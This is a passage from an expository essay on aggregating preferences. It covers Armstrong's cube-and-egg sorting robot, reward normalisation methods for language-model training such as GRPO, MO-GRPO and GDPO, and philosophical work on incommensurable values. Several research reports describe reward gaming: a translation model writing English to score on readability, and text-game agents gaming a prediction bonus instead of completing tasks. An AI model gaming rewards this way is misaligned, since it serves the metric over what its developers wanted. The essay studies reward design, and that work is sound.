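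A meta-preference of weight 1 would have removed the preference about moving right and cut "floor over belt" from 2 to 1. No remaining comparison would have involved a cube that had left the room, so the equal-average default would have put such a cube close to 0, above a cube still on the belt. This weak meta-preference for ignoring the belt would therefore have given the robot a reason to let cubes leave the room.

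I'm also not convinced that a meta-preference's power should depend only on the weight of each comparison. If the belt had a hundred squares, an egg leaving the room would be about 100 worse than an egg at the left end, but the preference about each step would still have weight 1. The same mild meta-preference would therefore delete it. Many human concerns work this way. Someone might care only a little about each further person who escapes a famine but enormously about the difference between none and a million. A slight wish to worry less about strangers shouldn't erase that larger concern.

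Human meta-preferences are also more complicated than the robot's. *Conditional meta-preferences* observes that many of them are conditional, such as wanting to adopt a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it, or wanting to give up a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. A fixed subtraction can't express these. The AI system would first have to predict whether the condition would hold, and for the philosophical example it would need to know which arguments count as convincing.

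### A penalty for uncertain weights

So far the calculation has ignored the standard deviations. Armstrong therefore gives the robot a third meta-preference, this one about the procedure, which is to reduce each weight by its standard deviation before combining preferences. Standard deviations of 1 for the comparison between bins and 2 for the comparisons with the floor reproduce his results.

| | Stated | After symmetry | After the uncertainty penalty |
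|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes: right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Cubes: each comparison with the floor | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Eggs: right bin over wrong bin | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Eggs: each comparison with the floor | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Fitted value of C | 10.46 | 9.84 | 9.00 |
| Fitted value of E | 8.60 | 9.22 | 8.40 |

Because this preference is about the method, Armstrong blends the functions with and without the penalty, giving the penalised version the weight w of the third meta-preference and the ordinary version a default weight d. If w and d are equal, the blend is 9.42C + 8.81E. The ordinary meta-preferences are weighed only against the robot's other preferences, but this one is weighed against d, which the designer chooses. A large enough d would make the robot's opinion of the method irrelevant.

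The penalty is crude. It always lowers an answer, although noise makes answers too high about as often as too low. It also removes weak preferences much more easily than strong ones. A standard deviation of 2 reduces a weight of 20 by a tenth and a weight of 2 to zero. The preferences that vary most with phrasing may be the ones a person has thought about least, which would justify the discount, but they may also be the ones she feels torn about.

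### When it matters who does the sorting

Armstrong then adds a second robot. Let U be the value of what the first robot has sorted and U′ the value of what the second has sorted. Beforehand, the first robot says it doesn't care which of them does the work, which gives the utility function U + U′. Halfway through, it says it wants to catch up while it is behind, but once it is level or ahead, it again doesn't care who does the next job. Armstrong calls this an identity preference because it concerns the robot's own part in the outcome.

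The smaller of 2U and U + U′ captures this. When the robot is behind, 2U is the smaller, so only its own work counts. When it is ahead, U + U′ is the smaller, so everyone's work counts equally. The next table shows what happens when somebody sorts another object worth 9.

| Scores so far | Who sorts the object | Gain in U + U′ | Gain in the smaller of 2U and U + U′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for this robot, 30 for the other | This robot | 9 | 18 |
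| 10 for this robot, 30 for the other | The other | 9 | 0 |
| 30 for this robot, 10 for the other | This robot | 9 | 9 |
| 30 for this robot, 10 for the other | The other | 9 | 9 |

A sum with different multipliers would not work either, because fixed multipliers cannot reproduce a preference that changes with the score. In 2U + U′, for example, the robot's own work always counts twice as much as the other's, whether the robot is behind or ahead.

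Real answers would not switch so sharply at the moment the scores are equal, so Armstrong uses a smoothed minimum. One common version, with V₁ = 2U and V₂ = U + U′, is

−(1/λ) log( e^(−λV₁) + e^(−λV₂) )

where a larger λ makes the switch sharper. Write p for the share of V₁, which is e^(−λV₁) divided by the sum of the two exponentials. A small increase in the robot's own score then counts 1 + p, and a small increase in the other's counts 1 − p. Far behind, these are about 2 and 0. When the scores are level they are 1.5 and 0.5, and far ahead they are both about 1. (A footnote of Armstrong's gives the two weights as proportional to p and 1 − p. That can't be right, since a robot far ahead would then value only the other's work, which contradicts his own description.)

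As with any minimum, the result depends on where each score starts. If we credited the second robot with 20 points from an earlier shift, the first robot could go from level to behind and stop caring about the second robot's work.

Armstrong says that, unless the robot has a meta-preference, a default has to settle whether to use the answer it gave beforehand or the one it gives halfway through. Suppose the robot strongly wants to follow the preferences it will later have, but wrongly predicts that it still won't care who does the work. The AI system respects that wish by correcting the prediction and using the smoothed minimum. Some people would instead want their earlier answer used, because they trust the judgement they make before a contest more than the one they make while losing it.

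### Purple objects and the price of keeping strange ones away

Next, purple cubes and purple eggs appear. Armstrong lists three ways to extend the utility function:

- Ignore purple objects. This requires a sharp boundary between a slightly purple red cube and a slightly reddish purple one.
- Treat them as partial cases. If an object counts as 60% a red cube, sorting it earns 60% of the usual reward.
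- Use the two spare bins. Purple cubes go in the second bin and purple eggs in the third, so the four bins run from the most cube-like objects to the most egg-like.

All three give the same result for every red cube and every blue egg, so the robot's earlier preferences can't be used to choose between them. The choice depends on how the learning algorithm extends concepts, on defaults or on meta-preferences. Armstrong later told AXRP that if a system's model of the world improves while its goals keep their original, naive definitions, things will go "hideously wrong". For this robot the damage would be small, because ignoring purple objects only leaves them unsorted.

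A purple icosahedron, a roundish solid with twenty flat faces, is harder to classify. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, and its shape resembles both a cube and an egg. The robot associates cubes and eggs most strongly with colour, which doesn't decide this case, and next with how sharp the edges are, so it treats the icosahedron as closer to a cube. Armstrong admits that this depends only on how this robot connects its symbols to the world, and that another robot might treat the icosahedron as closer to an egg.

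Finally, objects arrive that resemble neither cubes nor eggs. Some are alive, some float, and some change shape as they move. Pressing a button would stop them from coming but would not bring any more cubes or eggs. How much is pressing it worth?

If the utility function contains only the bin terms, pressing the button is worth nothing, because the robot can ignore the objects. If it still contains the belt term, ignoring them is risky, since a strange object that leaves the room might count as a lost cube. Suppose an object counts as a cube to degree a and an egg to degree b. Letting it leave could cost 4.44a + 2b, and putting it in the wrong bin could also cost something. A robot that takes possible losses more seriously than possible gains would pay up to the smallest of these costs, which Armstrong writes as

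min( 4.44a + 2b, αb, βa )

where α and β are the multipliers on C and E. By his own definitions, the cube bin would lose βb and the egg bin αa, so he seems to have swapped the multipliers, but they are similar enough for this to make little difference. For an object that is half cube and half egg, with the original multipliers of 10.46 and 8.60, the smallest cost is 3.22 either way. If a hundred such objects were coming, the robot might give up 322, about the value of binning 31 red cubes. Armstrong adds that the true price depends on how busy the robot is, and can never exceed the cost of ignoring the object.

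Without that caution, the robot would put the half-and-half object in the cube bin, since it would gain 5.23 for the cube half and lose 4.30 for the egg half. The caution also depends on the belt term, which the robot's meta-preference removed, so once the robot has corrected its preferences, it has no reason to press the button. This suggests that if an AI system should avoid ambiguous situations, the caution should be built in separately, as it is in Armstrong's agenda.

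### What the example takes for granted

Until the purple objects arrive, the toy model assumes that the robot's symbols are grounded, so "cube", "floor" and "bin" already refer to the right things. It also assumes that machine learning can tell noise from real preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that he added the noise himself and then declared that the algorithm would identify it correctly. He thought this step would benefit most from a real learning agent.

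Armstrong also skips normalisation, since all the robot's weights are already in a common unit. With a person, much of the work would be putting "better in the cube bin" and "better to do my share" on one scale. Working through the example made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one he had used.

Published comments were few and friendly. A draft newsletter summary called the example a nice illustration of a very abstract algorithm and included a wish that more people would illustrate their algorithms this way. Another reader, who returned to the post later, thought models of people need exactly one more level of indirection than this. A model with too many levels may predict the world correctly but contain nothing we can point to as the person's desires, while one with too few fits human behaviour badly. The reader's example was a model built on survey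 answers, since people have trouble using a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not realise it. The reader wanted a model that learned about such habits from other kinds of data.

For cubes, the robot's two smaller gaps add up to 24, but it reports 20 for the whole distance. For eggs, they add up to 18, and it reports 17. A robot that understated large differences would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, the smaller reports are the reliable ones, and the values should be 12 and 9. Least squares instead treats the mismatch as an error and spreads it over all three comparisons, which gives 10.46 and 8.60.

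## The same steps in training language models

Developers who train language models combine preferences in much the way Armstrong proposed, but they start from scores instead of a person's mental models. They might want answers that are helpful, safe and not too long. Each quality has its own score, but training requires a single number for each answer.

### What pairwise choices leave open

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then adjust the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. If 88% of people pick the first answer, its score should be about 2 higher than the second's.

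Nobody compares answers to different prompts, so the choices don't fix a common zero for the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 for two pasta recipes mean the same as scores of −5 and −7 for two pieces of tax advice, since the first answer leads by 2 in both cases, and we can't tell from them whether the recipes are better than the advice. As *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out, we can add any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores without changing the model's predictions. The answers to each prompt are like one of Armstrong's groups of linked worlds, because no comparison connects them to the answers to other prompts.

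The gaps depend on how noisy the choices were. Suppose careful readers pick one answer 95% of the time, which gives a gap of 2.9. If tired readers decide a fifth of the comparisons by tossing a coin, the figure falls to 86% and the gap to 1.8, although the answers are the same.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for choosing the best of several answers with one model, but when we add two models' scores, the sizes of the gaps matter too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that keeps only each answer's rank, because a score gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality among some answers but not among others. One version spaces the ranks evenly from −1 to 1, which is Armstrong's rule of equal steps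 along a chain. It has the same weakness as that rule, since the best answer gets the same lead whether it is far better than the next or barely different.

### Adding scores from separate models

Separate reward models have no common unit. Suppose a developer trains a helpfulness model on close calls, where 75% of people typically agree, and a safety model on blatant cases, where 99% do. The typical gap between two responses' scores is then 1.1 for helpfulness and 4.6 for safety. Safety counts about four times as much in the sum only because its cases were easier to judge. If the developer also subtracts the length in words, a difference of a hundred words outweighs both.

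An early remedy, from the 2024 work on transforming rewards, replaces each score r with log σ(r), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r) turns the score into a probability that the answer is good. The transformed score flattens out as r rises, so extra helpfulness can't make up for poor safety. Suppose one answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and another scores 2 for both. The first answer has the higher raw total, 5 to 4. Adding the transformed scores ranks answers the same way as multiplying the probabilities, which puts the second answer ahead, 0.78 to 0.27.

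Like the other methods with diminishing returns, this one needs a meaningful zero, which the choices don't determine. If we add 4 to both safety scores, the safety model makes the same predictions, but the first answer now wins by 0.95 to 0.88. So someone has to choose a zero for each prompt before transforming the scores.

### Normalising within a group of answers

Many current methods take both the zero and the unit from a group of answers to the same prompt. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The language model writes several answers, and the training program scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The further the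 advantage is from zero, the stronger the push.

Subtracting the average score cancels any constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the unit. This is variance normalisation, with the sampled answers as the set of options. The rule is narrow because it resets the unit for every prompt.

Developers who train with several rewards have usually added them first and then normalised the total. The next table compares that with normalising each reward separately, for four answers and two rewards, A and B.

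| Answer | A | B | A + B | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

If we add first, A almost entirely determines the result. Answer 4 fails on B and still gets 0.90, while answer 1 passes on B and gets −0.90. If we normalise first, A becomes −1, 1, −1, 1 and B becomes 1, 1, −1, −1, so answers 1 and 4 tie.

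*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. When the rewards are uncorrelated, as they are here, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For A that is 5/5.02, or 0.995, and for B it is 0.5/5.02, or 0.10. The method, also called MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them together. With K uncorrelated rewards, every reward's correlation with the advantage is then 1/√K, which is 0.71 for both A and B.

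Correlated rewards cause the same double counting as in Armstrong's random dictator. If two of three rewards are identical and the third is independent, the formula in *MO-GRPO* gives correlations of 0.89 for the duplicates and 0.45 for the third. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations when it normalises, and can be combined with methods like *MO-GRPO*. But the combination multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so the duplicates still have more influence than the third reward. *CorrGRPO* claims only that the methods are compatible, not that combining them always improves results.

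### Translations that were not in Japanese

The clearest failure of adding rewards before normalising them is in a study by Ichihara and colleagues. They trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy (measured by BLEURT) and one for readability. The readability reward varied more within each group of translations. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

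They measured how often another language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose each trained model's translations over the original model's. They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

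Better balance between the rewards does not easily explain the largest figure. MO-GRPO left Qwen's accuracy score at 0.67 and raised its readability score only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the new translations 88.8% of the time, so something that neither reward measured must have improved.

MO-GRPO's normalising gave some protection against a badly designed reward, but added little once the reward was repaired. In a similar test with Chinese, 69% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, those figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge preferred the GRPO model's translations 71.5% of the time and the MO-GRPO model's 74.0% of the time.

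In a third experiment, one reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and a second reward was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, almost where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right behaviour when both rewards matter, but a method that had failed to learn would produce similar scores. They acknowledge that they used no human judges and tried no realistic task with three or more rewards, and that equal coefficients are a poor choice when one reward is for safety and another for style.

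### GDPO and the order of the steps

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA arrived at nearly the same method for a different reason. Suppose one answer fails two pass-or-fail tests and another passes one or both. Even though the rewards already share a scale, adding them and then normalising gives the same pair of advantages in either case, because dividing by the spread removes the size of the lead. Normalising each reward first gives the better answer twice as large a lead when it passes both tests as when it passes only one.

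One of their further examples doesn't work. They give three answers scores of 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another, so that each answer's total is 1, and write that GDPO would still give non-zero advantages. But the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero.

GDPO applies its weights after normalising, as Armstrong's scheme does. Weights applied earlier would have no effect, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive multiplier. Finally, GDPO normalises the totals over the whole batch of prompts, which stops them from growing as developers add rewards.

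Its first test was tool calling, where a language model must call the right software function in the right format. Correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3, and format scores were 0 or 1. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller. Without the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format and scored 0%.

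In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of the AIME competition problems, but 91.5% of its responses were too long. GDPO cut that share to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%, while GRPO cut it to 10.8% and lowered accuracy to 23.1%. In a coding task with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs.

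The weights had less effect than their definition suggests. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. The limit was easy to meet, so even a small weight was enough. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of over-long responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. How well training satisfies each preference depends on how hard that preference is to satisfy, as well as on the common unit and the weight.

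### When a reward barely varies

Dividing by a group's own spread can also give a reward too much influence. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and a style model gives all four almost the same score.

| Answer | Correct | Style | Correct, normalised | Style, normalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.501 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.499 | 1 | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.502 | −1 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
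| 4 | 0 | 0.498 | −1 | −1.26 | −2.26 |

If the differences in style are only noise in the scoring network, that noise now counts as much as correctness. Answer 3 is wrong, yet it gets almost the same score as answer 2, which is right. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the training signal is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so cutting their standard deviation to a tenth multiplies that minimum by a hundred, other things being equal.

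Adding first doesn't always prevent this. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text game, with 10 points for success and a tiny bonus for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group fails, only the bonus varies. If λ is the bonus's coefficient and s is the prediction score, with average s̄ and standard deviation σₛ, the advantage is

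(λs − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (s − s̄) / σₛ

and λ has cancelled. A bonus meant to be minor therefore gets full influence, however small its coefficient. All eleven runs that kept the bonus and the usual division failed. In the household game, the agents came to predict almost perfectly and succeed almost never. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, while removing only the division brought performance back to that of agents trained without the bonus. This is one researcher's preprint, but the algebra leaves little room for doubt about the cause. Wang adds that variance alone didn't explain the failures, since the agents also had to be able to game the bonus.

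A milder version affects ordinary pass-or-fail rewards. If a share p of the answers pass, GRPO gives an improvement on that prompt a weight proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). This expression equals 2 when half the answers pass and about 10 when 99% do. GRPO therefore favours very easy and very hard prompts, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends dropping the division by the standard deviation for this reason. *Part I* (2025) found that dropping it made training more stable when nearly all the rewards were alike. But in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, dropping it stopped the model from learning the format.

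Ichihara and colleagues also tested a fixed unit, which largely avoids these faults. They estimated each reward's average and standard deviation once, over a whole dataset, and used those figures for every prompt. This corresponds to a broad rule in the debate about moral theories. If style scores usually vary by 0.2, a difference of 0.001 counts for only 0.005 units, so the noise stays small. The fixed version did almost as well as MO-GRPO in the Japanese test and didn't reward English text. The researchers concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, though they warned that the figures differ from one kind of text to another.

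Normalising can give even a genuine difference too much influence once a model has nearly mastered a skill. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and seven have the right format. After normalisation, the correctness reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the format reward is 0.38 for the right format and −2.65 for the wrong one. If the badly formatted answer is correct, its total is −1.65, lower than the −0.62 for a wrong answer in the right format.

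*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of rewards whose batch average is close to their maximum. It multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the batch average rescaled so that the reward's lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. With s at 0.95 for format, 0.5 for correctness and γ at 0.75, the multipliers are 0.11 and 0.59. The correct but badly formatted answer now gets 0.31 and the wrong one −0.55. Like min–max, the method requires each reward's lowest and highest possible values. It is also sensitive to noise, because a reward that is low only because of errors looks like one with room to improve.

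### Later comparisons

Other teams have since compared GDPO with adding the rewards first, and their results conflict. The figures in the next table are percentages, except the HealthBench scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| Source and task | Add first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, AIME problems, 1.5 billion | 23.1 | 29.4 |
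| Wang and colleagues, four mathematics tests, 7 billion | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, five mathematics tests, 4 billion | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, tool calling, 7 billion | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, HealthBench, 14 billion | 0.232 | 0.207 |
| Montero and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5 billion | 70.4 | 71.9 |

GDPO did better in all six tool-calling comparisons in these papers, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Liu's and Montero's teams both describe correctness as having the larger scale in those comparisons, so these modest gains fit the theory. In the other tasks the rewards already had similar ranges, so normalising had little to correct, and the results were mixed.

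The collapse to 13.4% is the most striking result, since the model had scored 25.8% before training. The DVAO team also tested normalising each reward and adding the results without GDPO's final step over the batch. This scored 38.8%, almost the same as adding the rewards before normalising. So the separate normalisation can't have caused the collapse by itself, and the final step seems the most likely cause. But in tool calling with the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the final step lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 44.3%, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without it.

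DVAO, the Alibaba team's own method, scored 42.2% in the mathematics test, but this is weak evidence for equal influence because DVAO normalises each reward and then weights it by its standard deviation, which cancels the normalising. In the example with A and B, it gives −0.82, 1.00, −1.00 and 0.82, so A dominates as before. Compared with adding the rewards first, DVAO only makes the training signal smaller when the rewards disagree, which may help training but does not correct a difference in scale.

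HealthBench tests medical answers. In the *RVPO* experiments, another language model judged answers to each training question on 5 to 17 pass-or-fail criteria, some with more weight than others. Montero and colleagues applied those weights before normalising, so the weights cancelled out in GDPO but not in the version that added the rewards first. This may explain part of GDPO's lower score. Their own method replaces the average of the normalised rewards with a smooth minimum, like the one Armstrong proposed for preferences about identity, and takes the group's average as the zero. It scored 0.254, the best result at that size over five training runs. It also did better late in training, when the other two methods both fell to about 0.04. But it gives extra influence to whichever reward is lowest, even if noise made it low.

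### Pooling the choices of people who disagree

The group-normalisation results mostly concern scale, since the developer has a score for each quality and has to choose the units. When people with different preferences supply the comparisons, the data lack information about how much each person cares, and rescaling can't add it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as the identity of the person choosing. Its main theorem is that standard training on comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by the Borda count, which scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

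Suppose 55% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 55% of the time. Y beats X 45% of the time and Z every time, which averages 72.5%, so the reward model puts Y first. Without Z, X would have won by 55 to 45, so including an answer that everyone ranks below Y changes the winner from X to Y. Either X or Y could have the higher average utility, depending on how strongly each group feels, which the rankings don't show.

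Hidden context can also come from one person. If a reader judges by accuracy one day and tone the next, and nobody records which, the reward model combines her partial preferences by the same count. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. In experiments, this made chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to get round their safety training.

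*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average utility such pooling can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. The analysis puts everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it takes comparisons between people as given and studies only the information missing from their choices. It assumes that people choose between two options by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score difference of βg, where g is the difference in a person's utility between the options and β measures how reliably she chooses.

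Suppose β = 5, 70% of people prefer answer P to answer Q by 0.2, and 30% prefer Q to P by 1. Each person's worse answer has utility 0, so the average utility is 0.14 for P and 0.30 for Q. The majority pick P 73% of the time and the minority pick P less than 1% of the time, so P wins 51% of all comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons scores P higher, although the average utility of Q is more than twice that of P.

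This happens because a choice has only two outcomes. A small gap g raises the chance of picking the better answer from one half by about βg/4, but even the largest gap can't raise it by more than one half. Comparisons therefore under-represent strong preferences relative to weak ones, by a factor of up to about β/2. When β is large, a factor of about β/2 is also the best that any method can guarantee from comparisons alone. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time.

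*Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open exactly how much standard training loses in its usual settings, and whether a little extra information could do better than the limit. In the example, a rough report that the minority cares five times as much as the majority would be enough, since 30 × 5 is greater than 70 × 1. But people would have to report this on a scale that means the same for everyone.

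## Doing without a single scale

All the methods so far assign each world one number, so they need an exchange rate between any two of a person's preferences. They get this rate from a statistic, the person's own answers or a default. Some philosophers think certain pairs of preferences have no exchange rate. If they are right, anyone who builds a single utility function for a person has to invent part of it.

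### Preferences with no exchange rate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The two lives may be good and bad in such different ways that she prefers neither, yet doesn't think them equally good. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

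The free breakfast in Rome, which earlier distinguished unranked holidays from equally good ones, was an example of the small-improvement test. The best-known version comes from Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. A small pay rise at the law firm doesn't seem to make the legal career better than the musical one, so the two careers are neither ranked nor equal.

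Not everyone accepts this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in 2025, describes several other explanations. She may not know enough about the two careers to compare them. John Broome and others blame vagueness. They think "better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that either one career is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which of these is true. Ruth Chang thinks the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

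An AI system needs to know whether more information would help the person rank the two careers. If she is merely ignorant, a month in a law office might be enough, and the system should wait or help her find out. On the other two accounts, she could know everything about both careers and still give no ranking, so a system that needs a number would have to choose it for her.

Another of Raz's examples casts doubt on asking people for their exchange rates at all. Someone who is offered a large sum to leave her spouse for a month will probably be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of having such a relationship. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then everybody who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part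 in. That may be a problem for a general theory of value, but it matters less here, since Armstrong wants one person's preferences, including those that depend on conventions.

The main reply is that people trade such values off all the time. Elizabeth Anderson argues that when a comparison has no practical use, there is no truth about which thing is better, and that ranking every work of art would be foolish and boring. Chang answers that people sometimes have to make such comparisons, for example if a museum can save only one of two paintings from a flood. But the curator's choice doesn't prove that she ranked the paintings, because on Amartya Sen's account of rational choice she only needs to pick one that isn't worse than the other.

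Chang also has a stronger argument, which compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the bad one, each slightly worse than the last. Chang thinks such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

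Some philosophers reject that principle, but the series is useful even without it. If the democracy in the first example became poorer year by year until people starved, the woman would leave at some point. If the other country's government relaxed until only one minor newspaper was banned, she would probably leave too. She does weigh freedom against security, but only roughly, which suggests a range of exchange rates.

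*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that people usually weigh their values against each other within a particular task. It accepts a utility function for that task but objects to one that covers everything. It cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and warns that an AI system with complete preferences might steer people towards the careers it ranks highest before they have formed their own preferences. Armstrong's utility function carries this risk wherever a default has filled a gap in someone's preferences.

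### Views that only rank

A view may also rank every option without specifying the distances between them. Jennifer Carr discusses moral theories of this kind in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Any numerical scale misrepresents such a theory, because it adds distances that the theory doesn't specify. Giving the best of n options n points, the next n − 1 and so on still adds distances, because it makes all the gaps equal. Armstrong's rule of equal steps along a chain does the same. Reducing every theory to a ranking would avoid this problem, but it would lose distances that are important in some of the theories.

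Carr also doubts that theories that only rank options are believable. Suppose someone can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give it $4,999 or bomb a school. A theory that only ranks these options can put them in the right order but can't represent the bombing as far worse than the smaller donation, which she finds absurd. More plausibly, a theory contains some information about the distances between options, but not enough to determine exact numbers.

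She represents such theories with ranges. The latitude of Chile, for example, is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. The range reflects how far the country extends, not uncertainty about a single true latitude. The value of an option may be spread out in the same way.

### Sets of utility functions

Economists represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions and treat one option as better than another only if every function in the set agrees. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory of utility that doesn't assume people can compare every pair of options. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew one theorem as originally stated and showed that it holds under stronger conditions, for example if a finite number of linear functions define the ranking.

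Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a more general result. Suppose a person's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, except that she may leave some pairs unranked. Then there is a set of utility functions 𝒰 such that gamble p is at least as good as gamble q exactly when

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in 𝒰.

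The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones, and the set is essentially unique.

Carr has an example with three options and two functions. Someone is torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant, and a $1 discount at the Taiwanese one doesn't settle it. If the discount is worth 0.1, the values are:

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese, $1 off | 3.1 | 1.1 |
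| Taiwanese, full price | 3 | 1 |
| Indian | 1 | 3 |

Both functions rank the discounted Taiwanese meal above the full-price one, which rules out the full-price meal. They rank the discounted meal and the Indian one differently, so both remain. As with the weeks in Rome and Lisbon, no single utility function could reproduce this pattern.

Recording only each option's lowest and highest values isn't enough either. The full-price Taiwanese meal and the Indian meal both range from 1 to 3, yet the discounted meal is better than only one of them.

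Sets of functions also handle the philosopher Caspar Hare's puzzle about gambles. Suppose a coin toss will send her to one of the two restaurants. On plan X she goes to the Taiwanese restaurant on heads and the Indian one on tails, with $1 off either way. Plan Y swaps the restaurants and has no discount. She can't rank the two meals, so X doesn't give her a better meal on either heads or tails. But under both functions X has an expected value of 2.1 and Y has 2, so X is better. Hare also thinks she should choose X.

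An advantage of requiring agreement is that the functions don't need a common unit, because multiplying u₁ by 10 changes none of these comparisons. Rules that choose between the remaining options usually do need one. For example, a cautious rule might pick the option whose lowest value is highest. That is the discounted meal, whose lowest value is 1.1, compared with 1 for the Indian meal. If we multiply u₁ by 10, the Indian meal's lowest value rises to 3 while the discounted meal's stays at 1.1, so the rule picks the Indian meal.

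The drawback is that the method often gives no answer. If someone has 20 unrelated preferences and we treat each as a separate function, the chance that all 20 agree about two randomly chosen options is about one in 500,000. Carr admits that when theories only rank options, the available rules forbid hardly anything. The person can narrow the set by limiting her exchange rates, as when she said that a step of creepiness was worth between 2 and 10 smiles. The set then contains one function for each rate in that range. But those limits are themselves a rough comparison of strengths.

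Combining two vague views raises a further problem. In another of Carr's examples, two equally probable theories each have two functions, x and y. To compare acts A and B, we average one function from each theory.

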